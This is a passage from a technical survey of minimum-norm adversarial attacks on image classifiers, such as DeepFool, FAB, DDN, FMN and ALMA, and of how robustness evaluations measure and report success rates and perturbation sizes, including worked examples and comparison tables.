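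The best value of c varies greatly between images. Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST networks and found best values from about 2⁻¹¹ (0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). The values tended to be higher on adversarially trained networks, as the linear example would predict for networks whose boundaries are further away. An attacker who reuses a value tuned on a naturally trained network may therefore fail on an adversarially trained one, even where adversarial examples exist. A value tuned on an adversarially trained network may succeed on both but overstate the distances on the naturally trained one.

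Searching over c for each image mostly avoids this problem, but every value tried needs a full optimisation. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each. They also recommend starting from several random points, no farther from the original image than the best adversarial example found so far.

The perturbations from this attack can be so small that rounding each value to the 256 levels of an image file moves the image back across the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner round the image and, if the attack no longer works, change one pixel value at a time until it does. They report success rates only for images that have been through this process.

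### Boundary methods: DeepFool and FAB

DeepFool needs no constant c. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with the case of a linear classifier, where the nearest boundary has an exact formula. For each wrong class k, let the gap be the correct class's logit minus that of class k, and let w_k be the gradient of z_k minus the gradient of the correct logit. The distance to the boundary with class k and the perturbation that reaches it are

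distance = gap / ‖w_k‖₂ and δ = (gap / ‖w_k‖₂²) · w_k

Suppose an image has two values and logits of 2 for cat (the correct class), 1 for dog and 0 for truck. Suppose also that w_dog = (1.2, 1.6), with length 2, and w_truck = (3, −4), with length 5. The distance to the boundary is 1/2 = 0.5 for dog and 2/5 = 0.4 for truck. Truck is nearer, although it has the lowest logit, because its gap closes faster. The perturbation is 2/25 × (3, −4) = (0.24, −0.32), which has length 0.4 and closes the gap exactly, since 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2.

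A neural network is only approximately linear near any image, so DeepFool takes this step, recomputes the logits and gradients, and repeats until the label changes. Because the steps often end on the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

For other norms, the distance formula divides by a different norm of the gradient. For ℓ∞, this is the ℓ1 norm, which gives distances of 1/2.8 ≈ 0.36 for dog and 2/7 ≈ 0.29 for truck. Truck is closer, so DeepFool moves every value by 0.29. As in FGSM, the step follows the gradient's sign, but DeepFool calculates its size rather than having the user choose it.

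Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. Each step is the shortest route from the current image to the estimated boundary, but a series of these steps need not end at the boundary point nearest the original image. DeepFool also stops at the first success, so it does not go on to shorten the perturbation.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, addresses both weaknesses. It estimates the nearest boundary as DeepFool does, and then:

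1. It finds the nearest point on the estimated boundary that is also a valid image, once from the current image and once from the original. DeepFool ignores the pixel range at this stage and clips afterwards, which can pull the image off the boundary.
2. It moves to a weighted average of these two points. The original's weight is d/(d + d₀), up to a fixed maximum, where d and d₀ are the distances of the current and original images from the estimated boundary. The weight is small when the current image is close to the boundary, because the estimate is reliable there. An extrapolation factor can carry the step slightly past the boundary.
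3. If the new image is adversarial, FAB records it and shrinks the perturbation by 10%, so that the search resumes nearer to the original.

At the end, FAB uses three more forward passes to look for a closer adversarial example on the line between the best one found and the original. Random restarts begin at half the smallest distance found so far. Croce and Hein added FAB's main changes to DeepFool in stages, testing on an adversarially trained MNIST network, and found that each one improved the results.

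Like the DLR loss, FAB is unaffected by rescaling the logits, because the scaling constant cancels in its distance formula. It therefore avoids the rounding problem that can stop PGD with cross-entropy. But FAB and DeepFool require a lot of computation when there are many classes, because each step needs a gradient for every class they consider.

### Adjusting the norm: DDN and FMN

The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN), which Rony and colleagues proposed, handles the two aims separately. The gradient determines only the direction of the perturbation. Its length ε depends only on whether the last image was adversarial. Starting from the original image with ε = 1, each iteration has five steps:

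1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image and scale it to length α.
2. Add the scaled gradient to δ.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image is adversarial and by 1 + γ if it is not.
4. Rescale δ so that its length is exactly ε.
5. Clip the image to the valid pixel range and round it to the 256 levels of an image file.

The attack returns the closest adversarial image it has seen. The step length α starts at 1 and falls gradually to 0.01.

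Scaling the gradient in step 1 keeps the early steps as large as intended even when the image is confidently classified and the cross-entropy gradient is tiny. Cross-entropy can also grow without bound, so in a penalty method it can outweigh the term for perturbation size. DDN avoids this problem because it doesn't add the two terms together.

Rony and colleagues derived γ from the way image files store pixels. The smallest possible change to an image moves one value by 1/255, and because of the rounding in step 5, the attack must be able to reach a length below 1.5/255 to find it. If every image along the way is adversarial, the length after K iterations is (1 − γ)ᴷ, so they required

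(1 − γ)ᴷ < 1.5/255, or γ > 1 − (1.5/255)^(1/K)

For K = 100, the right-hand side is about 0.05. A larger γ would also reach the smallest change in time but would search less finely. Increasing the length by 5% 100 times multiplies it by about 130, which is more than enough to reach the largest possible ℓ2 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image, √3,072 ≈ 55.

Each step changes the length by 5%, but the search can locate the boundary more finely than that. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies the length by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ² = 0.9975, so once the steps alternate across the boundary, each success is 0.25% shorter than the last. Suppose the boundary in the current direction is at distance 0.8. The length first rises to 1.05 and then falls by 5% at a time to 0.812, where the image is still adversarial, and 0.772, where it is not. The next increase gives 0.810, which is adversarial again,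 and the following successes are at 0.808 and 0.806.

DDN needs far fewer steps than Carlini–Wagner. On a naturally trained MNIST network, 100 iterations of DDN gave an average perturbation size within 5% of what Carlini–Wagner reached with about 54,000 gradient computations per image.

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to other norms. Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, point out that DDN always rescales the perturbation to length ε, which works badly for norms that favour a few large changes. FMN instead projects the perturbation back after a gradient step only if its size exceeds ε. For ℓ0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

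FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits and starts without a preset ε. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary with the same linear formula as DeepFool:

new ε = ‖δ‖ + gap / ‖∇gap‖

The second norm measures the gradient and is the dual of the attack's norm, such as ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack. If an ℓ2 perturbation has length 0.3, the correct class leads by 1 logit and the gradient has length 4, the new limit ε is 0.3 + 1/4 = 0.55. After the first success, FMN multiplies ε by 1 ± γ as in DDN, but whenever it decreases ε, it also caps it at the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. In Pintor and colleagues' experiments, γ fell from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001, so the last adjustments were tiny.

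FMN can also start from an image of another class. It first searches the line between that image and the original for an adversarial example near the decision boundary, then continues from there. This helps when the gradients near the original image are uninformative.

### Adjusting the penalty: PDPGD and ALMA

Two later attacks again use the weighted sum of perturbation size and loss, but change the weight during the run, so they don't need a full optimisation for each weight.

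Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the search as a game between two players. The first changes the perturbation δ to minimise λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂L, where L is a smooth loss based on the difference of logits. The second sets the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. It raises λ₂ while the network still labels the image correctly and lowers it after the attack succeeds. The first player needs the smooth loss for its gradient, but the second adjusts the weights using the network's label instead.

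Ordinary gradient steps work poorly for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, which have sharp corners, and not at all for ℓ0, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. PDPGD therefore takes the gradient step on the loss alone, then applies a correction, called a proximal step, that makes the perturbation smaller in the chosen norm. For example, if the changes are (0.30, −0.05, 0.12) and the threshold is 0.1, the ℓ1 correction moves each change toward zero by up to 0.1, which gives (0.20, 0, 0.02). The ℓ0 correction sets changes smaller than the threshold to zero and keeps the rest, which gives (0.30, 0, 0.12). In colour images, an attacker who counts pixels instead of separate colour values can set a pixel's three changes to zero together.

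ALMA, the Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks, uses a different rule for the weight. Rony, Granger and colleagues adapted the method from a standard technique for constrained optimisation in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020). The penalty curve is steep while the network labels the image correctly and flattens once the label is wrong. After each update of the image, the slope of the curve at the current point becomes the new weight, so the weight rises while the attack is failing and falls once it has succeeded.

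The standard technique nearly finishes minimising with one weight before updating it. This was too slow for an attack with a few hundred iterations, so ALMA updates the weight at every step. These frequent updates made the weight fluctuate, so ALMA averages each new value with the earlier ones. On one MNIST image, this smoothing reduced the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. The step size stays constant until the attack first succeeds, then decays to a hundredth of its starting value.

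Rony and colleagues also show that a penalty method can fail even when it searches over c. On CROWN-IBP, an adversarially trained MNIST network, Carlini–Wagner succeeded on only 3% of images with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, while ALMA succeeded on every image in 1,000 steps. ALMA also needs no projection or norm-specific correction, so it can minimise other measures of difference, including a standard measure of colour difference and LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares images using the internal features of a neural network.

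### Counting changed values: σ-zero

The ℓ0 norm needs special treatment because it counts how many input values are changed. Reducing a change from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves the count the same. Only reducing the change to exactly zero lowers the count, and the gradient does not indicate that this would help.

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack works around the problem by eliminating pixels. It runs the ℓ2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the misclassification, and permanently restores it to its original value. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the ℓ2 attack fails. A different order of elimination might have left fewer changed pixels, so the final count is again only an upper bound on the minimum.

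Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to this sum, a change of 0.03 contributes 0.47, and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The attack follows the slope of the sum to shrink the small changes.

σ-zero divides this sum by the number of values in the image, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and adds a loss. The loss is zero if the network mislabels the image. Otherwise, it is the correct class's lead in logits plus 1. Any adversarial image therefore scores better than any correctly labelled one, however many values it changes, and the attack has no constant c to tune. Once the image is adversarial, only the size term has a gradient, so the search turns to removing changes.

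The approximation tends to leave many changes that are tiny but not zero, so after each step σ-zero sets to zero every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. It raises the threshold slightly when the image is adversarial and lowers it when it is not, much as DDN adjusts its norm. Both the threshold adjustments and the steps become smaller during the run. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for every network and dataset, and counted each colour value separately.

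### Turning a fixed-limit attack into a smallest-perturbation attack

An attacker can also use any fixed-limit attack to search for the smallest perturbation by running it at several limits, usually chosen by binary search. If the attack succeeds at a limit of 4, the next run uses 2. If that run also succeeds, the search continues between 0 and 2, and otherwise between 2 and 4. Each run halves the interval, so nine runs after the first reduce its width from 4 to less than 0.01.

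Binary search assumes that an attack which fails at one limit would also fail at every smaller one. This is true of an exact method but not of real attacks. Suppose the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.9 and the run with a limit of 1 misses it. The search then tries only limits above 1 and returns a larger distance, which is a valid but looser upper bound.

The repeated runs also take a lot of computation. In the ALMA paper, Rony and colleagues combined binary search with a targeted version of APGD in ℓ2 and compared it with ALMA. The table gives the median distance and the number of forward passes per image, averaged over four networks for MNIST and three for each of the other datasets. The number of backward passes was similar.

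| Dataset | APGD with binary search: distance | Forward passes | ALMA: distance | Forward passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2.52 | 12,271 | 1.61 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 5,345 | 0.38 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | 0.34 | 6,096 | 0.35 | 1,000 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the search over limits found distances as good as ALMA's but took five to six times as much computation. On MNIST it took twelve times as much and its average distance was worse, although it did slightly better than ALMA on two of the four networks.

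APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in July 2026, searches over perturbation limits within a single run. It keeps APGD's gradient steps and projection but gives each image its own limit, initially set from the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. APGDmin shrinks the limit towards the best distance found so far after a success and expands it after a failure. These changes become smaller over the run, as in FMN.

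APGDmin scales APGD's step size in proportion whenever the limit changes, because a step that suits a limit of 1 would be too large for a limit of 0.1. At APGD's checkpoints, it still halves the step size when appropriate, but it restarts from the closest adversarial example instead of the image with the highest loss. Scionis and colleagues ran APGDmin for 500 steps per image, or 1,000 forward and backward passes in total, compared with more than 10,000 for the binary searches in the table.

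## How success rate and perturbation size are measured

A smallest-perturbation attack returns a distance for each image, while a fixed-limit attack returns only success or failure at its limit. Researchers summarise these results in several ways, and the choice of summary can reverse the ranking of the attacks.

Let dᵢ be the size of the perturbation that an attack found for image i. Set dᵢ = 0 if the network already mislabels the unaltered image, and dᵢ = ∞ if the attack fails. With N test images, the attack success rate at a limit ε is

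S(ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[dᵢ ≤ ε]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is the share that remains:

R(ε) = 1 − S(ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[dᵢ > ε]

At ε = 0, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. The success rate with no limit on perturbation size, S(∞), is the share of images for which the attack found any adversarial example.

The mean perturbation distance usually covers successes only. If the attack succeeds on K images, it is

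mean over successes = (1/K) Σ dᵢ, summed over those K images

*Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) states this convention explicitly, but many papers do not.

The median is the middle value when all N distances are sorted, with failures counted as ∞. Cinà, Rony and colleagues point out in *AttackBench* that it is also the limit at which the success rate reaches 50%. If more than half of the attempts fail, there is no finite median. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues had to leave blanks for this reason in their targeted tests of SparseFool, an attack that tries to change few pixels.

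Which measure a paper reports depends partly on convention. Brendel and colleagues reported success rates for ℓ∞, where PGD needs a preset limit on perturbation size, and median perturbation sizes for the other three norms, where most attacks search for the smallest perturbation.

### Two attacks on five images

Suppose attacks A and B run on the same network and the same five images, all of which the network first classifies correctly. They need these distances:

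| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | fails |

A does better on every image. The summaries disagree:

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate with no limit | 100% | 80% |
| Mean over successes | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean over the four images that both attacks solved | 0.5 | 0.6 |
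| Median, with failures as ∞ | 0.6 | 0.7 |

B has the lower mean over successes only because it failed on the hardest image, so its average excludes that image. A succeeded on it with a perturbation of 3.0, which is three fifths of A's total. The median ranks the attacks correctly as long as it includes B's failure. Without the failure, B's median would be 0.6, the midpoint of 0.5 and 0.7, which equals A's median.

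A few resistant images can raise the mean distance considerably, even when the attack succeeds on every image. If 990 images need a distance of 0.5 and ten need 20, the mean is 0.695, which is 39% above the median of 0.5. An attack that failed on those ten images would look better, because the mean over its successes would be only 0.5.

When a paper reports both the success rate and the mean perturbation size, a reader can check how much the images where the attack failed might matter. Zhang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 500 ImageNet images. L-BFGS succeeded on 95.8% of them at a mean ℓ2 distance of 2.000, and a Carlini–Wagner run that averaged 116 iterations succeeded on all of them at 3.030. The two means over all 500 images would be equal only if the 21 images L-BFGS missed needed an average distance of (500 × 3.030 − 479 × 2.000) / 21 ≈ 26.5. That is unlikely, so L-BFGS probably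 did find smaller perturbations than this Carlini–Wagner run. If the success rate were 60%, a reader could conclude very little from the same check.

### The robustness curve and the area under it

The robustness curve plots R(ε) against ε, so it contains the success rate at every limit. For the two attacks on five images, the success rates are:

| Limit | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
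| Attack A | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Attack B | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

B never has the higher success rate, but the two attacks tie at some limits, such as 1.0, and a paper that tested only at those limits would report no difference.

The area under the curve has a simple meaning. For a single image, 1[dᵢ > ε] equals 1 while ε is below dᵢ and 0 from then on, so the area under it is a rectangle of height 1 and width dᵢ. Averaging over the images gives

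∫₀^∞ R(ε) dε = (1/N) Σᵢ ∫₀^∞ 1[dᵢ > ε] dε = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ

The area is therefore the mean of the smallest distances the attack found, with zero for images the network already mislabels. Dividing the area by the clean accuracy gives the mean over the images the network classified correctly before the attack. For attack A, the strips under the curve add up to 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 2.2 × 0.2 = 1.0, which matches its mean.

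Attack B's area is infinite because its curve never falls below 20%. Researchers therefore stop the integral at some limit T, which is equivalent to replacing every distance above T, including the failures, with T. At T = 3 the areas are 1.0 for A and 1.08 for B, and at T = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.68. A now ranks ahead, as it should, because its area is smaller. The limit also reduces the influence of resistant images. The fifth image contributes 60% of A's area at T = 3 but only a third at T = 1. The drawback is that the result depends on T. Scionis and colleagues set T at the distance where the combined attacks leave no image correctly classified, and both they and Cinà and colleagues base their attack scores on the area up to that point.

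Because the area is a mean, two very different curves can enclose the same area. One network might classify nearly every image correctly under small perturbations and then fail abruptly as they grow, while another misclassifies many images under small perturbations but still classifies the rest correctly under larger ones. Which network is preferable depends on which perturbations matter in the application.

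Real curves do cross. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, published medians and robust accuracies side by side for eight CIFAR-10 networks. These are four of them under BIM, the iterative attack with signed steps, in ℓ∞:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Median distance | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (0.031) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naturally trained | 92.6% | 0.002 | 0.0% |
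| Adversarially trained with PGD | 87.3% | 0.030 | 48.3% |
| RSE (averages predictions over random noise) | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |
| Convex (trained for provable robustness) | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |

Each row gives three points on a robustness curve: the clean accuracy at a limit of 0, 50% accuracy at the median, and the accuracy in the last column at 8/255. RSE starts about 20 points above Convex and is still slightly ahead near 0.017, but it is 11 points behind at 8/255 (about 0.031), so the curves cross between 0.018 and 0.031. A paper could therefore rank either network as more robust, depending on the measure it uses.

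The table also shows how a single limit can hide differences between networks. A fifth network, DeepDefense, had a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255, the same as the naturally trained network, although its median perturbation was only half as large (0.001). Once an attack succeeds on every image, its success rate can't show how small a perturbation would have been enough. Brendel and colleagues avoided this by choosing a separate ℓ∞ limit for each network, such that the best attack left an accuracy of roughly 50%. The resulting success rates distinguish the attacks well but can't be used to compare the networks, because the limits differ.

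### Success without a limit

With no limit on the perturbation, an attack could replace the image with another that the network labels differently, so an adversarial example exists for every image unless the network gives every image the same label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that a working attack should eventually reach 100% success, and that a lower rate is a sign of a faulty attack. Some attacks do fall short, such as one library's version of DeepFool, which reached only 84.9% against CIFAR-10 networks in the AttackBench ℓ2 tests.

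Some robustness claims cannot be true of any network. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. The network must give all these identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most 10% of them. For MNIST, Carlini and colleagues report that the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so no network's median adversarial perturbation can be larger than that distance.

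The original evaluation of AI-Guardian, a defence against adversarial examples, broke this rule. According to *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), the reported attack success rate stayed below 30% even at an ℓ∞ limit of 2.0. A limit of 1.0 already permits every possible image, so the low rate could only be due to the attacks failing to find adversarial examples that existed. A new attack then reached 92% targeted success at a limit of 0.25.

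A second warning sign in AI-Guardian's published plots was that the success rate sometimes fell as the limit rose. The true rate can't fall, because every perturbation that fits within a small limit also fits within a larger one. A curve from a smallest-perturbation attack can't fall either, because it counts the distances below each limit. A fixed-limit attack is run separately at each limit, so a poor run shows up as a dip in the curve.

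A 100% success rate is only a minimum requirement for an attack with no limit on perturbation size, because the perturbations may be enormous. For such attacks, Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean or median perturbation size, or preferably the full curve of success rate against perturbation size, instead of a single success rate.

### Which images and labels count

The formula for S(ε) counts images that the network already mislabels as successes, as Liu and colleagues and Cinà and colleagues do. Dong and colleagues leave them out of untargeted success rates, which changes the formula to

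S_correct(ε) = (R(0) − R(ε)) / R(0)

In the tests at 8/255, BIM's success rate over all images would be 51.7% on the PGD-trained network and 65.7% on Convex, a gap of 14 points. Among the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, the rates are 44.7% and 48.3%, a gap of 3.6 points. Most of the difference in robust accuracy between these two networks therefore comes from their difference in clean accuracy.

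How a paper treats images that the network already mislabels also affects the distances it reports. Pintor and colleagues assign these images a distance of 0. If they make up 20% of the images, the median over all images is the 37.5th percentile of the remaining images, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. A paper that drops the mislabeled images reports a larger median for the same attack and network.

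The choice of target can matter more. Suppose an image of a cat needs a perturbation of size 0.5 to be classified as a dog, 0.9 as a deer and 1.6 as a truck. An ideal untargeted attack needs 0.5, a targeted attack with a random target needs 1.0 on average, and one with the hardest target needs 1.6. Carlini and Wagner reported all three cases separately. Brendel and colleagues ran both untargeted and targeted versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same networks. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the median ℓ2 distance was 0.75 for untargeted attacks and 1.20 for targeted ones. On a naturally trained ImageNet network, the medians were 0.14 and 0.44. The targeted median was 1.6 times the untargeted one on the first network and 3.1 times on the second, so no fixed factor converts one kind of result into the other.

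A low targeted success rate also doesn't imply high robust accuracy, because an attack that misses its target class may still cause a misclassification. For the same reason, targeted attacks can strengthen an untargeted evaluation. Scionis and colleagues run a separate targeted attack for each of the nine most probable wrong classes and count any misclassification as a success.

When researchers run several attacks, they can combine the results for each image or compare the attacks' averages. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1, 2 and 3 out of five and another on images 3, 4 and 5. Each leaves a robust accuracy of 40%, but every image has an adversarial example, so the network's robust accuracy is 0%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack:

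R(ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ minₐ 1[dᵢ,ₐ > ε]

where dᵢ,ₐ is the distance that attack a found for image i.

### What the attack returns and how long it runs

DDN returns the closest adversarial image it finds during its run. If it returned the last image instead, the distance would usually be larger, and a run that ended on an image that wasn't adversarial would count as a failure. Cinà and colleagues found that many implementations return only the last image, so their benchmark keeps track of the best one itself.

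Rounding to the 256 levels of an image file matters most for the smallest perturbations. Brendel and colleagues attacked the naturally trained ImageNet network at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.0006, or about 0.15/255. PGD reduced its accuracy to 51.0%, and their own attack reduced it to 37.0%. An image file can't store a change smaller than 1/255, so rounding the perturbed images would restore the originals and return the network to its clean accuracy. At a limit of 8/255, a pixel value can move by up to eight levels, so rounding makes far less difference. Omitting the rounding therefore tends to make naturally trained networks look more fragile, compared with adversarially trained ones, than they would be with real image files.

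The ℓ2 size of a perturbation depends on the size of the image. If every value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 size grows with √n, where n is the number of values, as *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) notes. A change of 8/255 to every value therefore has an ℓ2 size of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, 12.2 on a 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet image and 16.2 on a 299 × 299 one. Because ImageNet networks vary in input size, Dong and colleagues divided ℓ2 distances by √n.

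Longer runs find smaller perturbations, so a comparison of attacks also needs a common measure of computation. The number of iterations is not a suitable measure, because some attacks pass the image through the network several times per iteration. Cinà and colleagues stopped every attack after 2,000 forward and backward passes in total. Pintor and colleagues set the number of steps so that each attack made at least 1,000 forward passes. In one of their two comparisons, they also ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the best settings for that image. This is fair to attacks that need tuning, but counting only one run then understates the computation used to get the result.

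A tight cap on iterations makes little sense when judging a network. Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. They advise doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate stays the same.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Many papers test 1,000 images, which are only a sample of those the network could be given. A success rate p measured on N random images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.5 and N = 1,000, this is 1.6 percentage points, and the usual 95% range is 1.96 times as wide, or about ±3 points. Using the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images narrows the range to ±1 point.

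For 1,000 distances sorted from smallest to largest, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the 469th to the 531st. These are roughly the perturbation limits at which the robustness curve crosses 53% and 47%. The median is precise if the curve is steep between those limits.

Two attacks on the same 1,000 images can differ by much less than 3 points and still differ reliably. Most images are easy for both attacks or hard for both, and these cancel out of the comparison. Only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds matter. If A alone succeeds on b images and B alone on c, the difference in success rates is (b − c)/N, with a standard error of

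√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Suppose attacks A and B are run on the same 1,000 images. A succeeds on 520 and B on 500, including 25 images where only A succeeds and 5 where only B does. The difference is 2 points, and the formula gives a 95% range of about ±1.1 points. If the attacks had run on two separate samples of 1,000, the range would have been ±4.4 points, too wide to tell which attack was better. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur only about three times in 10,000.

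The two success rates alone aren't enough to calculate b and c. Brendel and colleagues tested PGD and their own attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. PGD left an accuracy of 57.1%, and the Brendel attack left 57.0%. This net difference of one image out of 1,000 could mean that the Brendel attack alone succeeded on one image and PGD alone on none, or, for example, on 41 and 40 images. On the corresponding MNIST network, the accuracies were 60.1% and 49.1%, a net difference of 110 images, which is too large to be chance whatever the values of b and c.

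Pairing also helps when comparing distances. Attack A's distance was exactly 0.1 smaller than B's on each of the four images where both succeeded, a consistent advantage that is easy to miss in two separate averages. Researchers can pair networks in the same way if they test them on the same images.

Sampling error reflects only the choice of images. It doesn't include the variation between random starts, which repeated runs can measure, or the adversarial examples that every attack missed. Missed examples always make a network look more robust than it is, and testing more images doesn't reduce this error.

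### What a paper needs to report

The most useful thing to publish is the distance for every image, because readers can then calculate any of these measures and make paired comparisons themselves. A paper that publishes only summaries needs to state:

- the network's clean accuracy, the number of test images and how the researchers chose them
- whether images that the network already mislabels count, and if so, whether they enter the average distance as zeros
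- the norm, the pixel scale and the image size, and for ℓ0 whether it counts pixels or colour values
- whether the attack is targeted, and how the researchers picked the targets
- the success rate with no limit and at several stated limits, or the whole curve
- how the mean or median treats failures
- whether each distance belongs to the best or the last image of the run, and whether it applies before or after rounding
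- the attack's implementation, loss, steps and restarts, the total number of forward and backward passes, and how many settings the researchers tried

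## Controlled experiments: the same attacks on both kinds of network

To measure the effect of adversarial training, an experimenter ideally trains two networks that differ only in their training images, then runs the same attacks on both with the same test images. Each attack has to generate new adversarial images for each network. In one test by Mądry and colleagues, a PGD-trained network classified 86.0% of adversarial images correctly when PGD had made them for a naturally trained network, but only 50.0% when PGD had made them for the PGD-trained network.

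### One limit, two ways of training

Mądry and colleagues came close to the ideal design in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They trained a narrow and a wide version of one architecture, each once on natural images and once on PGD adversarial examples, and attacked all four networks with perturbations limited to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
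| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow, naturally trained | 92.7 | 27.5 | 19.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Narrow, PGD-trained | 79.4 | 51.7 | 55.9 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide, naturally trained | 95.2 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3 | 56.1 | 60.3 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

Every attack in the table succeeds less often on the PGD-trained networks, but the size of the benefit depends on the attack. For the wide network, PGD training raises accuracy by 23 percentage points under FGSM, 46 under seven-step PGD and 42 under 20-step PGD. FGSM understates the benefit because it misses many adversarial examples on the naturally trained network. The benefit is slightly smaller at 20 steps than at seven because the extra steps lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy by another 4.2 points, while the naturally trained network's accuracy is already close to zero at seven.

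Adding a small random step before FGSM makes the attack stronger on both naturally trained networks but weaker on both PGD-trained ones. A likely reason is that the loss of a naturally trained network curves sharply near the original image, so the gradient there is a poor guide and measuring it a short distance away helps. If the loss of a PGD-trained network is closer to linear, the random step only wastes part of the allowed perturbation.

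20-step PGD succeeded on 96% of the images that the naturally trained wide network had classified correctly before the attack, and on 48% for the PGD-trained wide network. The success rate for the narrow PGD-trained network was 45%, so the wide PGD-trained network's higher robust accuracy comes from its higher clean accuracy.

On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, a single FGSM step reduced the naturally trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The PGD-trained network kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. These results are from the field's early years. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Cinà and colleagues list has a robust accuracy of 63.9% under ℓ∞ attack, compared with 45.8% for the wide network in the table.

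### Smallest perturbations on CIFAR-10

Rony and colleagues compared the two kinds of network using three attacks that search for the smallest perturbation in ℓ2 norm: Carlini–Wagner with nine values of its constant c and up to 10,000 steps for each, DeepFool with 100 steps, and DDN with 1,000 steps. The last row of the table combines the three attacks image by image. The PGD-trained network is the one Mądry's group released.

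| Attack | Success without a limit (%), natural | PGD-trained | Mean ℓ2 distance, natural | PGD-trained | Accuracy at 0.5 (%), natural | PGD-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.134 | 0.691 | 0.2 | 57.1 |
| DeepFool | 99.3 | 95.6 | 0.509 | 1.486 | 38.3 | 64.7 |
| DDN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.143 | 0.673 | 0.1 | 56.9 |
| Best of three | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.128 | 0.660 | 0.1 | 56.1 |

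With no limit on perturbation size, the combined attacks find an adversarial example for every image on both networks, so the success rate doesn't show the benefit of adversarial training. The mean perturbation size does, because it is 5.1 times as large on the PGD-trained network. At a limit of 1.0, accuracy falls to zero on the naturally trained network and to 24.4% on the PGD-trained one.

DeepFool gives a ratio of only 2.9, although its distances are the largest on both networks. Suppose an attack returns k times the true smallest distance. The ratio it measures between two networks is then

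measured ratio = true ratio × (k on the adversarially trained network / k on the naturally trained network)

If an attack overestimates the required perturbation by the same factor on both networks, the error cancels in the ratio between them. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's mean perturbation is 4.0 times the best-of-three mean on the naturally trained network but 2.3 times on the PGD-trained one, so DeepFool makes adversarial training look less effective than it is.

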